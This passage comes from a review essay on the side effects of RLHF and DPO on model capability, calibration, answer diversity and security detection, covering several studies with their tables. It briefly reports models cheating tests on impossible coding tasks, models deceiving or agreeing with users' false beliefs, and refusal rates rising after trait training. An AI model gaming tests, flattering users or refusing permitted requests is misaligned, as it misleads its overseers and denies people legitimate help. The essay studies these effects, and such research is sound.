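Doubling the gain in reward requires four times the KL divergence from the starting model. Some of the reward gained late in training may also be spurious. Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on separate halves of their data, then used one to train the assistant and the other to evaluate it. Their scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used in training gave higher scores.

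Lin and colleagues then compared ways to reduce the loss. They tried stopping early, penalising changes to the weights, training only a small set of added weights, and penalising changes to the model's outputs. Each method reduced the loss and also gave up some reward. The best trade-off came from averaging each weight of the model before RLHF, $\theta_0$, with the same weight after it, $\theta$:

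$$\theta_{\mathrm{avg}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta$$

Averaging requires no further training, and the developer can try several values of $\alpha$ on a finished model. Averaging also did better on two of three benchmarks than replaying pretraining data, a method similar to OpenAI's remedy, even when the team replayed four times as much pretraining data as RLHF data. Lin and colleagues suggest that replay did worse because even that much text was only about 0.01% of the model's original pretraining data.

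Their explanation for why averaging works starts from a simplified classifier. Two models each rely on $n$ features of the input, $n_o$ of which they share, and each feature fails with probability $p$. The benefit of averaging is larger when the two models' tasks are similar than when they are unrelated. With $s$ standing for $(1-p)\sqrt{n}$, the difference is

$$F_p\!\left(s\,\sqrt{\frac{2n}{n+n_o}}\right)-F_p(s)$$

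where $F_p$ is a cumulative distribution function, so it rises with its argument. If the models share no features, the factor multiplying $s$ is $\sqrt{2}$, the same improvement in signal over noise that comes from averaging two independent measurements. If they share all their features, it is 1 and averaging adds nothing. On this account, averaging helps most where conversation and the benchmark tasks draw on similar information but the two models have learned to use different parts of it.

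Lin and colleagues expected such overlap in a model's early layers, where general features such as word representations should be useful for almost any task. They split OpenLLaMA's 26 layers into three blocks and averaged one block at a time. Averaging the first block improved both the reward and the benchmark scores, and it did so in models trained with PPO and DPO too. The result fits the explanation, although the mathematics describes a one-layer classifier, not a language model.

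The recommended value of $\alpha$ is 0.2, so by the formula the model takes only a fifth of each weight from the RLHF version. Lin and colleagues report that this reduces the loss without hurting alignment, which is hard to reconcile with their main comparison, where every method lost some reward. They also tested a variant with a different ratio for each block on Zephyr 7B, an assistant trained with DPO. Its win rate against GPT-4 on a set of user requests rose from 8.1% to 9.3%, its reading score from 37.5 to 38.9 and its translation score from 36.6 to 37.2. These gains are small, and the comparison omits Zephyr's scores before DPO, so it cannot show how much of the original loss the averaging recovered.

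### A staged curriculum

Results since 2025 are mixed on whether the loss is still a normal part of preference training. In *Curriculum-RLAIF*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models with reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a language model replaces the human judges. In the conventional version, the reward model learns from pairs of ordinary answers, which are often so alike that the judge mislabels many of them. The staged version uses the same number of pairs but starts with easy ones, made by prompting for one good answer and one bad one. It then moves to pairs of one prompted answer and one ordinary answer, and finishes with pairs of ordinary answers.

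| Model | Test | Before | After conventional training | After staged training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 2B | MMLU | 42.3% | 40.8% | 42.8% |
| | GSM8K | 21.5% | 20.9% | 22.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | MMLU | 68.2% | 66.8% | 68.3% |
| | GSM8K | 58.9% | 59.1% | 59.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | MMLU | 77.0% | 75.4% | 78.8% |
| | GSM8K | 80.2% | 79.8% | 81.1% |

Conventional training lowered five of the six scores, and staged training lowered none. The figures come without error bars, but the error can be roughly estimated. Suppose that the team used the full test sets and that exactly one of the two versions is right on 12% of questions, the typical share that Singh found for compressed models. The standard error of a difference is then about 0.3 points on MMLU, which has some 14,000 questions, and about 1 point on GSM8K, which has 1,319. The falls of 1.4 to 1.6 points on MMLU are well outside that error,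 but every change on GSM8K is within it. The table is therefore evidence about exam knowledge but very weak evidence about mathematics. The estimate leaves out variation between training runs.

The loss on MMLU did not shrink as the models grew, unlike in Anthropic's 2022 results. It was 1.5 points for the smallest model and 1.6 for the largest. Better alignment also did not require a larger loss. When GPT-4o compared answers for helpfulness, it preferred the conventionally trained Llama model to the original in 90% of comparisons, and the stage-trained model to the original in 95%. The stage-trained model gained more alignment by this measure and kept its MMLU score. The rising loss that Lin and colleagues (2023) measured is therefore not a fixed amount per unit of reward, and it may depend on how good the reward model is.

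*Curriculum-RLAIF* attributes the difference to noisy gradients early in training, which may overwrite general knowledge. This explanation is incomplete, because only the reward model trains in stages. The assistant trains afterwards with ordinary PPO, so the order of the pairs can affect its knowledge only through the rewards it receives.

### Reinforcement learning for beneficial traits

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI reported no loss in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (June 2026). They used a language model to help write conversations that exercised fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and caution about irreversible harm. Each conversation came with criteria for a good response, and the reward favoured responses that showed the trait. They replaced 5% of the data in a standard reinforcement learning run with these conversations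 and compared the result with a model trained from the same starting point, with the same amount of computing, on only the standard data.

| Test | Standard data only | With 5% trait data | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.715 | 0.762 | +4.7 (+2.2 to +7.1) |
| HMMT (competition mathematics) | 0.662 | 0.710 | +4.8 (−1.1 to +10.7) |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.234 | 0.305 | +7.1 (+4.8 to +9.4) |
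| Instruction following | 0.164 | 0.176 | +1.2 (−3.5 to +5.9) |

The gains in science and software engineering are clear. The interval for instruction following includes a loss of three points, so that ability may have declined.

The main difference from the earlier studies is the baseline. Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with GPT-3, and the RLAIF study compared each model with itself before training. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared two models that had both been through reinforcement learning. If the standard run lowered some ability by five points, both models would have the same loss and the table would not show it. The table does show that moving 5% of a training run from standard data to trait data did not reduce these four scores.

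The rest of the training data matters too. For 95% of the run, the model in OpenAI's study trained on the standard mixture. If that includes mathematics and coding problems, as such mixtures now often do, it would protect those skills much as pretraining text protected InstructGPT's HellaSwag score. The assistant in the RLAIF study trained only on alignment tasks. The source of the reward also differs, and written criteria for each conversation may be less noisy than a judge's choice between two similar answers. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement, and no one has yet varied them one at a time.

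The same experiment provides strong evidence that alignment training can affect conduct far from its own subject. In one version, the 5% consisted only of health conversations. The resulting model did better than the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. On coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, its score for not cheating the tests rose from 0.136 to 0.400. OpenAI also trained a model on the full multi-domain set of conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness. That model did not improve significantly on the alignment and health evaluations, so the change in conduct came from the reward and not just from the new subject matter. It is less clear whether the reward also produced the gains in science and software engineering, because the comparison covered only alignment and health.

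The refusal rate also rose, from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chat and from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations. To check whether refusals explained the better alignment scores, Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the two models only on questions both had answered. The trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations. Answer quality therefore rose, while coverage (the share of requests answered) fell slightly. The everyday chat results give little evidence of how far coverage would fall on emails and code that resemble an attack.

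### What capability checks leave out

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes AI agents that invent and test training methods to fix ten faults in other models, such as deception and giving in to a user's mistaken belief. The methods largely preserved general ability, partly because a separate program tested every trained model on MMLU, GSM8K and IFEval (a test of instruction following) and rejected any method that clearly lowered one of the scores.

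The check is also lenient, because it rejects a method only if the 95% confidence interval for the trained model lies entirely below the base model's result. On a test of 500 questions where the base model gets 60% right, that interval extends about four points in each direction, so a model that had lost four points would pass. Some methods still failed. The team also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, and for at least one fault, the human idea with the best safety score failed the capability check. Loss of ability therefore remains an ordinary outcome of alignment training when nobody screens for it.

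Chen and colleagues measured ability only in mathematics, college-level knowledge and instruction following, and they acknowledge that their methods "may harm unmeasured capabilities". The other recent studies share this limitation to varying degrees. SWE-Bench Pro comes closest to security work, since finding and repairing a vulnerability is a kind of software engineering, but a model can write good patches without being able to recognise a malicious email.

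### Calibration

Accuracy also leaves out whether a model knows when it is likely to be wrong. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its record, so that about 80% of the answers it holds with 80% confidence are correct. Researchers usually sort answers into bins by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(b)-\mathrm{conf}(b)\big|$$

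Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, $N$ is the total, and the other two quantities are the bin's accuracy and average confidence.

The best-known comparison of calibration before and after post-training is in OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report of 2023. On part of MMLU, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy grew from 0.7 percentage points to 7.4. GPT-4 is now an old model, and the comparison covers all of its post-training, so supervised fine-tuning may have contributed to the change. The size of the effect is still useful for judging how much harm poor calibration could do. If a filter deletes 1,000 emails that a model calls phishing with 95% confidence, a calibrated model would misclassify about 50 of them, while one that is overconfident by seven points would misclassify about 120.

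A security team can correct overconfidence of this kind with a set of labelled emails. If 88% of the emails rated as phishing with 95% confidence turn out to be phishing, the team can read 95% as 88%. Any such rescaling works only if higher confidence still goes with a higher chance of being right.

In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) measured how well token entropy separates right answers from wrong ones in aligned models. Token entropy is a measure of uncertainty that is high when the model spreads probability over many possible next tokens and low when it puts most of it on one. On 500 GSM8K problems, the AUC was 0.72, meaning that a random wrong answer had higher entropy than a random right one 72% of the time. Accuracy was 84.4% on all the problems and 93.2% on the half with the lowest entropy. About 61 of the model's roughly 78 errors were in the higher-entropy half. A signal this good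 would greatly help an analyst who could review only half of a model's verdicts.

Token entropy gave almost no signal on TruthfulQA, where the AUC was 0.52. It was informative in half of the test's 24 subject categories, but in the other half the model was more certain when it was wrong. Good results on mathematics therefore do not show that token entropy works for factual judgements, and it would need separate testing on phishing or malware.

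Liu also tracked token entropy through training. It fell from 1.175 nats in the base model to 1.055 after SFT and 0.776 after DPO, with about 70% of the fall at the DPO stage. This is equivalent to going from a choice among 3.2 equally likely tokens in the base model to 2.2 in the final model. A model that has become more accurate ought to be more certain, so lower entropy isn't a fault in itself. A study would also need to measure accuracy at each stage to show worse calibration.

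RLHF can change how confident a model sounds without changing its probabilities in the same way, so a cautious tone is poor evidence that those probabilities are uncertain. InstructGPT often hedged, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this was partly because they had told their contractors to reward humility. Yet in a test of social bias, where a model divides its probability between two versions of a sentence, InstructGPT became more certain when the prompt asked it to be respectful, whether or not the version it favoured was a stereotype.

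Training can also improve how a model reports uncertainty. Liu cites research in which instruction tuning made stated confidence more accurate, and claims harm only for methods that rely on repeated samples. One of the ten faults in Chen and colleagues' study was answering confidently without signalling ignorance. For this fault, their agents began with supervised fine-tuning and switched to preference optimisation when it worked better. How preference training affects expressed uncertainty appears to depend on which answers it rewards.

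### Variety of answers

RLHF tends to make a model's answers to the same prompt more alike. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk et al., 2024), the standard reference, compared SFT and RLHF on summarisation and instruction following. RLHF models performed better than SFT models on inputs unlike the training data, and their advantage grew as the inputs became less familiar, but their outputs were much less varied. The better performance on unfamiliar inputs is encouraging for a security team. The loss of variety may seem harmless, since few analysts want many different verdicts on the same email.

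Variety does have a use in estimating uncertainty. Many tools ask a model the same question several times and treat disagreement as a warning. A common measure, semantic entropy, groups answers with the same meaning and calculates

$$H=-\sum_c p(c)\log p(c)$$

where $p(c)$ is the share of answers in group $c$. If seven of ten answers agree and the other three give a second answer, $H$ is 0.61. If all ten agree, $H$ is 0, whether they are right or wrong.

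Liu asked aligned models each TruthfulQA question ten times and counted how often all the answers fell into one group. This happened on 40% of 790 questions by a strict measure based on shared word pairs, and on 79% by a looser measure of similar meaning. Raising the sampling temperature makes a model choose less likely words more often, but the strict figure was still 38% at a temperature of 1.5. On the affected questions, semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.50, equal to chance, because its value is zero for every question in the group and there is nothing to rank. Token entropy had an AUC of 0.60 on the same questions, so the probabilities still contained some information about errors that the samples no longer did.

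Suppose a model gives the word "phishing" a probability of 0.97 for one email and 0.999 for another. The probabilities show lower confidence for the first email. Someone who can't see them and asks ten times instead will get ten identical verdicts 74% of the time for the first email and 99% of the time for the second, and will usually be unable to tell the two apart. A team that wants a warning signal from an aligned model should use token probabilities if the provider makes them available, and should not treat ten matching answers as ten independent opinions.

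It is much more certain that variety is lost than how much of the loss comes from preference training. In Liu's largest contrast, the share of questions with a single group of answers rose from 1.0% for the base version of Qwen3 14B to 28.5% for the aligned version. That contrast covers every stage of post-training. It may also reflect a difference in form, because a base model that answers and then drifts into unrelated text will produce ten different strings even if it gives the same answer each time.

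Liu's comparison of training stages, which is the basis for blaming DPO, avoids both problems but shows a much smaller effect. In the training sequence that produced Zephyr from Mistral 7B, the share was 0% for the base model, 1.5% after SFT and 4.0% after DPO. If this comparison used 200 questions, as several of Liu's experiments did, the last step would be a rise from three questions to eight. Liu reports that the differences between stages are statistically significant, and they point in the same direction as Kirk and colleagues' results, but they do not show that DPO caused most of the 28.5% in Qwen.

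Among other models, the share was 5.5% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, 1.0% for an aligned Mistral 7B, and only 0.5% for a Tülu 3 model that had gone through both DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Preference training therefore does not inevitably cause a severe loss of variety. However, verifiable rewards may have their own effect on variety. Liu cites an analysis in which they raised the entropy of individual tokens but made the final answers more alike.

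Developers have several ways to preserve variety during training, such as adding an entropy bonus to the DPO objective or choosing preference pairs in which the better answer is also rare. Users may be able to recover some variety without retraining. Liu also cites research on a prompting method called Verbalized Sampling, which restored about 67% of the base model's variety. If a prompt can bring back the other answers, at least part of the narrowing is a change in behaviour rather than a loss of knowledge.

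## Two controlled experiments on tasks the training did not target

Two single-author preprints from 2026 tested specifically for side effects. Each author trained one model and tested it on tasks outside the training objective. Yuan used DPO on preference pairs that a language model helped to write. Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, used supervised fine-tuning for the main experiment. Both methods are closely related to RLHF, but neither author used reinforcement learning from human judgements. The test questions are financial and social, but some of the tasks resemble steps in security work, such as sorting requests into categories and extracting fields from a document.

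### A financial assistant trained with DPO

Yuan fine-tuned Qwen3.5 4B, a small open model, on 862 example responses about the reports that companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The DPO stage then used 549 preference pairs. In 378 pairs, the preferred answer was a detailed analysis of about 200 words, and the rejected answer was a shortened version without the numbers, dates and section references. In the other 171, both answers were commands to a software tool, identical except that the rejected one named the wrong tool.

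The training loss combines DPO with an SFT term:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(g)-\lambda\,\ell_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token of an answer, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The preference gap $g$ is $\beta\,(h(y_w)-h(y_l))$ from the ordinary DPO loss, with $\beta$ at 0.5 and each $h$ divided by the number of tokens in the answer. It measures how much more the trained model favours the preferred answer than the reference model did. Averaging over tokens prevents the model from widening the gap on the style pairs through length alone. The SFT term keeps the preferred answer likely. Without it, DPO can lower the probability of the preferred answer along with that of the rejected one, a fault called likelihood displacement.

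Each of the three tests had 160 questions. In the extraction test, the model had to copy a company's stock ticker, a section name and a date from a passage into JSON, a structured text format that programs can read. In the second test, it had to write a tool command, also in JSON. In the routing test, it had to assign a user's request to one of five categories and output only the category's label. Yuan trained the model eight times with different random seeds and compared each run with the SFT model, using an equivalence margin of 5 points chosen in advance.

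| Task | SFT examples | DPO training pairs | Before DPO | After DPO | Change in points | Runs within 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 0 | 0 | 97.5% | 97.0% | −0.55 | 8 of 8 |
| JSON tool calls | 276 | 171 | 98.8% | 95.2% | −3.52 | 7 of 8 |
| Routing | 130 | 0 | 93.8% | 63.6% | −30.16 | 0 of 8 |

Extraction passed the equivalence test and tool calls narrowly failed it. Routing lost almost a third of its accuracy.

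Whether the preference data covered a task does not explain these results. The preference pairs included neither extraction nor routing, yet only routing performance broke down. The pairs did include tool calls, which still got slightly worse. Across the eight runs, the model gave wrong answers to 45 tool-call questions it had previously got right. Of those answers, 35 had the wrong stock ticker, and only seven named the wrong tool, which was the one mistake the preference pairs penalised.

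Yuan suggests that routing suffered most because a bare label is the format least like the long analyses that dominated the preference data. This is plausible, but extraction also requires terse output and suffered less. Extraction may have been helped by familiar content, since at least 81 of its 160 questions concerned the same company and filing section as a document used to make the preference pairs. The routing questions had no such overlap. Three tasks are too few to separate these explanations, and Yuan does not claim otherwise.

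### When the damage appeared

Yuan also saved copies of the model at step 20, at the end of training, and when the preference gap first reached 1, 3 and 5. Routing accuracy, averaged over the eight runs, did not simply decline as the gap grew.

| Point in DPO training | Preference gap | Correct label | Wrong label from the list | No valid label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 20 | 0.8 | 85.2% | 14.8% | 0.1% |
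| Steps 24–30 | 1.1 | 81.6% | 17.7% | 0.7% |
| Steps 84–98 | 3.1 | 58.7% | 21.7% | 19.6% |
| Steps 112–138 | 5.1 | 62.6% | 24.1% | 13.3% |
| Step 180 | 6.7 | 63.6% | 25.8% | 10.6% |

More than a quarter of the final loss had occurred by step 20. Yuan notes that some of this early drop may come from starting at the full learning rate, without the usual gradual increase. The largest fall, of about 23 points, came between gaps of 1 and 3.

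Midway through training, the model began to invent labels, such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2", that were in the right style but were not among the five it could choose from. It did this less often later, which accounts for the small recovery in accuracy. Meanwhile, the share of valid but wrong labels kept rising. The recovery varied between runs, with final accuracy ranging from 49% to 77%. A developer who trained the model only once could have reported a loss as small as 17 points or as large as 45.

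### A scoring error that looked like a collapse

In a pilot run, extraction accuracy appeared to fall to 55% when the preference gap reached 3. The scoring program required an exact match, and the model had started to write "1" where the reference answer was "Item 1". Of the 72 answers marked wrong, 69 differed from the reference only in this way. Yuan wrote a rule to treat the two forms as the same and finalized it before the main experiment. Across the eight runs, strict matching would have given an accuracy of 0.616 at the same gap, while the corrected score was 0.988.

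The corrected score is the right measure of whether the model could still find the information, but the change in format could also matter to a user. A program that looks up sections by their full names would have failed on about 37% of the answers at that point, and on about 9% at the end of training. It is useful for a developer to report both scores separately because a few lines of code can fix the format but not a wrong answer.

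The routing loss is large enough that scoring or chance is unlikely to explain it, but it is less clear that DPO caused it. Yuan compared the trained models only with their starting point. The study had no control model given the same extra training on financial text without the preference term, and no run without the SFT term. The loss could therefore come from either term or from their combination.

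Several features of the experiment limit how far the result applies. The training changed only 0.034% of the parameters of one small model, through adapters on 8 of its 32 layers. The preference pairs were synthetic and easy to tell apart, whereas human raters often compare answers that differ only slightly. The advance plan reduces the risk that Yuan chose the analysis to suit the results, but nobody else can verify the plan's date. Two of the eight runs also repeated earlier pilots, although leaving them out does not change the verdicts.

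### A Korean model trained for style

The main strength of Han's study is that it has the control Yuan's lacks. Han trained Qwen3.8 27B to give shorter, less formal answers in Korean. Fine-tuning on 519 examples cut the typical answer from about 1,480 characters to 152, and the share of answers containing bullet points from 97% to under 1%. Han then looked at two behaviours that the training examples were not meant to change.

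One measure was how often the model answers questions it should leave open. KoBBQ, a Korean test of social bias, includes 8,139 questions whose text gives too little information to choose between people from different social groups, so the correct answer is "unknown". The original model chose a person or group 18.6% of the time.

To test whether the style caused any change, Han trained more versions on the same 519 prompts with the same settings, changing only the answers that the model learned to imitate. A neutral version used the full answers from before the style rewrite. Another used the openings of those answers, cut to the length of the styled ones. A third used short answers written to keep the hedges and clarifying questions. Han trained each version three times.

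| Text the model imitated | Typical answer afterwards (characters) | Change in answer rate, three runs (points) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short styled answers | 115 | +1.34, +0.46, +0.65 | +0.82 |
| Short answers with hedges kept | 195 | −0.64, +1.71, −2.52 | −0.48 |
| Full answers cut short | 1,306 | −0.58, −0.01, −0.87 | −0.49 |
| Full answers | 1,294 | −1.39, −1.60, −1.60 | −1.53 |

The full answers came from the same Qwen model that Han was training, so the neutral version was in effect trained on its own answers. Its answer rate still fell by about 1.5 points. Comparing the styled model only with the original would therefore have underestimated the effect of style, giving 0.8 points instead of the 2.3-point difference between styled and neutral text (95% interval 1.2 to 3.6).

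That difference is better supported than the change from the original model. Many KoBBQ questions are variations on the same template, and once Han allowed for this, only one of the three styled runs differed clearly from the original. The interval also treats the trained models as fixed, so it excludes variation between training runs. Three runs of each version give little information about that variation. Even if the two groups of three were perfectly separated, an exact permutation test would give a p-value no lower than 0.10.

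The experiment also does not show which feature of the style matters. The model trained on shortened answers fell between the styled and neutral versions, but it still wrote long answers. Shortening the answers also removed most of their hedges and clarifying questions, so length was not the only difference. The version meant to separate length from hedging gave results too scattered to interpret. Han set the rules for interpreting both controls in advance and reports both as unresolved.

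### More answers or different answers

A rise in stereotyped answers could mean that the model now answers more questions, or that it chooses the stereotyped option more often when it does answer. Han separates the two with an identity. If $A$ is the share of ambiguous questions the model answers and $L$ is the share of those answers that are stereotyped, then users see stereotyped answers at the rate $S=A\times L$, and the change between an original model (subscript 0) and a trained one (subscript 1) is exactly

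$$\Delta S = L_0\,\Delta A + A_1\,\Delta L$$

In the first styled run, $S$ rose by 1.24 points. The higher answer rate accounts for 1.15 of those points and the second term for 0.09. Across 17 comparisons between the original model and a trained one, the second term never exceeded 0.45 points, while the first term ranged from −13.4 to +1.5. The formula always holds, but it does not require the second term to be small.

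The small second term does not show that the model's underlying preference for stereotypes stayed the same, because $L$ covers different questions before and after training. The same problem appears in a later stage, where Han trained the styled model with DPO on 2,757 preference pairs to make it leave ambiguous questions open. The number of stereotyped answers fell from 1,397 to 535, but their share of the answers the model gave rose from 86% to 93%. Almost all of the remaining stereotyped answers were on questions where the model had given a stereotyped answer before. The higher share does not mean the training failed, because the model had stopped answering many of the questions, and those it still answered were disproportionately the ones where it chose the stereotype.

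This DPO stage also raised the share of answers containing non-Korean text from 4.9% to 20.7% on 637 unrelated prompts, because the model inserted fragments of Chinese. The preference pairs concerned social questions and were not meant to change the script of other answers.

### Missing risk warnings

Han also measured whether the model gives financial risk warnings without being asked. Korean industry rules call for such warnings when a firm recommends investments, for example that the investor may lose the original sum or that deposit insurance does not apply. Han checked for five of them with two programs that search for typical wording, one strict and one looser. By the strict count, the original model gave 27.6% of the warnings called for and the styled model gave 6.1%. By the looser count, the figures were 36.4% and 14.0%, so the fall was about 22 points on both counts.

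The styled model's answers were also far shorter, which left less room for warnings. Han first adjusted for length statistically, which reversed the direction of the effect, but rejected that analysis because training had itself changed the length. Han then used a larger set of prompts and instructed both models to write answers of a given length.

| Length requested | Styled minus original, looser count (points) | Styled minus original, strict count (points) |
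|---|---|---|
| None | −22.3 | −21.8 |
| 100 characters | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| 200 characters | +0.7 | −0.3 |
| 400 characters | −5.1 | −3.3 |
| 800 characters | −5.3 | −4.4 |

At 100 and 200 characters, the difference is too small to distinguish from zero. A gap of 3 to 5 points remains at the longer settings, which are a fairer test because an original model that gives few warnings in 100 characters leaves little room for a drop. Length is therefore enough to reproduce most of the loss, but Han does not conclude that training reduced the warnings in this way.

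Short answers can include warnings. Han trained another version of the styled model on 1,076 answers that included them, and it gave 94.5% of the required warnings by the strict count. When asked for 800 characters, this version typically wrote 620, while the original model wrote 1,062 and gave far fewer warnings.

Unlike the KoBBQ results, the disclosure results may include answers from the wrong model. The test program recorded the name of the model Han meant to query but did not check which model responded, and Han had reused the same connections for different models. Han acknowledges this in the methods section, but the paper ends with a note that the check took place. Typical answer lengths differed about thirteenfold across the sets of responses, so a complete mix-up seems unlikely, but nobody can now rule out a partial one. The two search programs also agreed far less often on the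 styled model's answers than on those of the model trained to give warnings, and Han has not checked either program against human readers' judgments. The 22-point fall is therefore less certain than the two programs' agreement on it suggests.

### Warmth or further training?

Neither study has a known independent replication, but two groups have run similar experiments on tone and disagree about the cause of the losses. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the assistant's replies in 1,617 conversations to be warmer, kept the content the same, and fine-tuned five models on the result. On four tests of factual and medical questions, the warm models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average. When the user also stated a false belief, the increase was 11 points. Scores on MMLU and GSM8K barely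 changed, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on MMLU.

As a control, Ibrahim and colleagues trained two of the larger models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, which suggests that warmth caused the added errors. They also report that warmth still added 7 points to the error rate after they adjusted statistically for answer length. Han abandoned that kind of adjustment, so the cold models are the better evidence. *Nature* published the study in April 2026 under a more cautious title, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*.

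Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that further training on ordinary chat is the main cause of the declines. They fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 15,870 conversations, with either the original answers or warm rewrites. The original answers often lowered accuracy as much as the warm ones did. For a DeepSeek model, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 82% to 55% with the original text and to 59% with the warm text. For a Llama model, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 74% to 65% with both. The losses mostly shrank when they trained the models on 4,803 examples from the same kinds of task as the tests, even with warm answers. Some of those examples came from the tests' own training sets, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

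The two results are compatible. Shi and colleagues used smaller models and about ten times as many conversations, both of which make forgetting more likely. The cold control covered only models of 32 and 70 billion parameters. Tone also mattered in some of the new results. On TriviaQA, the warm versions of the Llama and Qwen models each scored 4 points below the versions trained on the original text. Further training can lower scores whatever behaviour it rewards, so a fair control in a study of RLHF needs the same amount of training on the same prompts.

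Shi and colleagues also ran the experiment closest to RLHF, using reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded empathy. The model became more empathetic, but its recall of facts got worse and its statements contradicted its own beliefs more often. They call the result preliminary because it comes from a single run on one 7-billion-parameter model.

### Losing an ability and using it less often

Han distinguishes a model's capability from its emission, meaning what it puts in its answers. The disclosure data show that the styled model gave fewer risk warnings when nobody asked for them, not that it became unable to give them. It answered 89.8% of the KoBBQ questions that have an answer correctly, against 88.2% for the original model, so the change in how it handled ambiguous questions did not come with a general loss of skill at the task. The warm models that kept their mathematics scores but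 agreed more often with a user's false belief show a similar pattern.

The loss can be serious even when a model keeps an ability and only uses it less often. An investor who does not know about deposit insurance will not ask for a warning about it. Similarly, a model trained to be brief could write a malware report without the server address that would let a defender find other infected machines. A prompt can often fix such an omission, but only if the user notices it.

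Yuan's routing result is harder to classify. The invented labels look like changed behaviour, because they became about half as common later in training even though there were no routing examples to relearn from. A developer could eliminate them by restricting the model to the five valid labels. But even if the model then replaced every invented label with the correct one, accuracy would rise only to about 74%, some 20 points below the SFT model, because the model also chose the wrong valid label in other cases.

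Those errors could mean that the model had forgotten how to tell the categories apart or had become biased towards some of the labels. The probabilities Yuan measured do not show which. The correct routing label became about a quarter as likely per token as before DPO. Correct tool calls became about a third as likely, yet accuracy on them fell by only 3.5 points, because a model that always outputs its most likely answer stays correct until another answer becomes more likely than the right one. On extraction, Yuan also tracked two kinds of wrong answer and found that they lost more probability than the correct one in all eight runs. There is no such comparison for routing. Scoring all five labels for each request would show whether the correct one was still a close second or had fallen behind the rest.

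## Recognising phishing, malware and other harmful content

Nobody has yet shown whether RLHF makes a model better or worse at recognising malicious material. No known study tests the same model immediately before and after RLHF on phishing, spam, malicious code or malware reports. The same is true of hate speech and toxicity, where a model has to judge the kind of text it learned not to write. The experiment would take fairly little work, because large collections of labelled emails are public, and so are the checkpoints that Laubrock used for authorship judgements.

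### Security knowledge before and after DPO

The closest evidence is about DPO and comes from exam-style questions about security. In *RedSage*, Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues (2026) built an open security assistant from the base version of Qwen3 8B. They continued its pretraining on security text, fine-tuned it on 266,000 security conversations and general instructions, then ran DPO on the general-purpose preference data from Tülu 3. They ran the same tests on the model before and after DPO.

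| Test | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Threat-intelligence questions | 70.6% | 70.8% |
| Matching a vulnerability to its type of weakness | 76.7% | 70.6% |
| Average of nine public security tests | 81.3% | 81.1% |
| Average without the matching task | 81.9% | 82.4% |
| RedSage's own 30,000 multiple-choice questions | 85.7% | 84.8% |

The average score barely changed, but the score on the matching task fell 6 points. In that task, the model reads a description of a published software flaw and names its category in a standard list. The fall is too large to be chance on a test of 1,000 questions, but it may not reflect a loss of knowledge. The scoring program looked for a set pattern in the reply, so it would count a correct answer in an unexpected form as wrong, as happened in Yuan's extraction test.

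Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues at Cisco (2025) ran into this problem with the same task. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* compares the base version of Foundation-Sec-8B, a security model, with the version trained further with SFT and preference training, and reports "negligible differences" on three sets of security questions. It leaves out the matching task because instruction-tuned models often reply at length and ignore the short format of the worked examples. The comparison therefore omits the one public test on which RedSage got much worse, and it doesn't separate the effects of SFT from those of preference training.

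On RedSage's own multiple-choice test, accuracy fell by 0.9 points after DPO, a smaller loss but one less likely to be due to chance. It fell in all five subject areas, and the standard error of the difference is only 0.2 points if the SFT and DPO versions disagree on about 12% of questions. On 240 questions that call for a written answer, DPO raised accuracy. The SFT version was correct about as often as Qwen3 8B, and the DPO version about 7 points more often. A language model graded those answers and may have favoured the fuller style that preference training encourages.

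These results suggest that DPO on general data has little effect on a model's security knowledge and may help it explain that knowledge. They do not extend to detection, because none of the tests involves judging whether an email or file is harmful.

### Malware detection by five assistants

Nearly all studies of detection itself compare finished assistants. *Can Small GenAI Language Models Rival Large Language Models* (Meymani, Jelodar and colleagues, 2025) tested five instruction-tuned models on the source code of 5,000 malicious and 5,000 benign programs. The prompt told the model to act as a security expert and answer with one word, "malware" or "benign". The last two columns come from applying the signal detection formulas to the published rates.

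| Model | Malware caught | Benign code flagged | Sensitivity $d'$ | Criterion $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 1.3B | 94% | 86% | 0.5 | −1.3 |
| Phi-4 mini | 91% | 19% | 2.2 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 31% | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 73% | 3% | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 66% | 2% | 2.5 | 0.8 |

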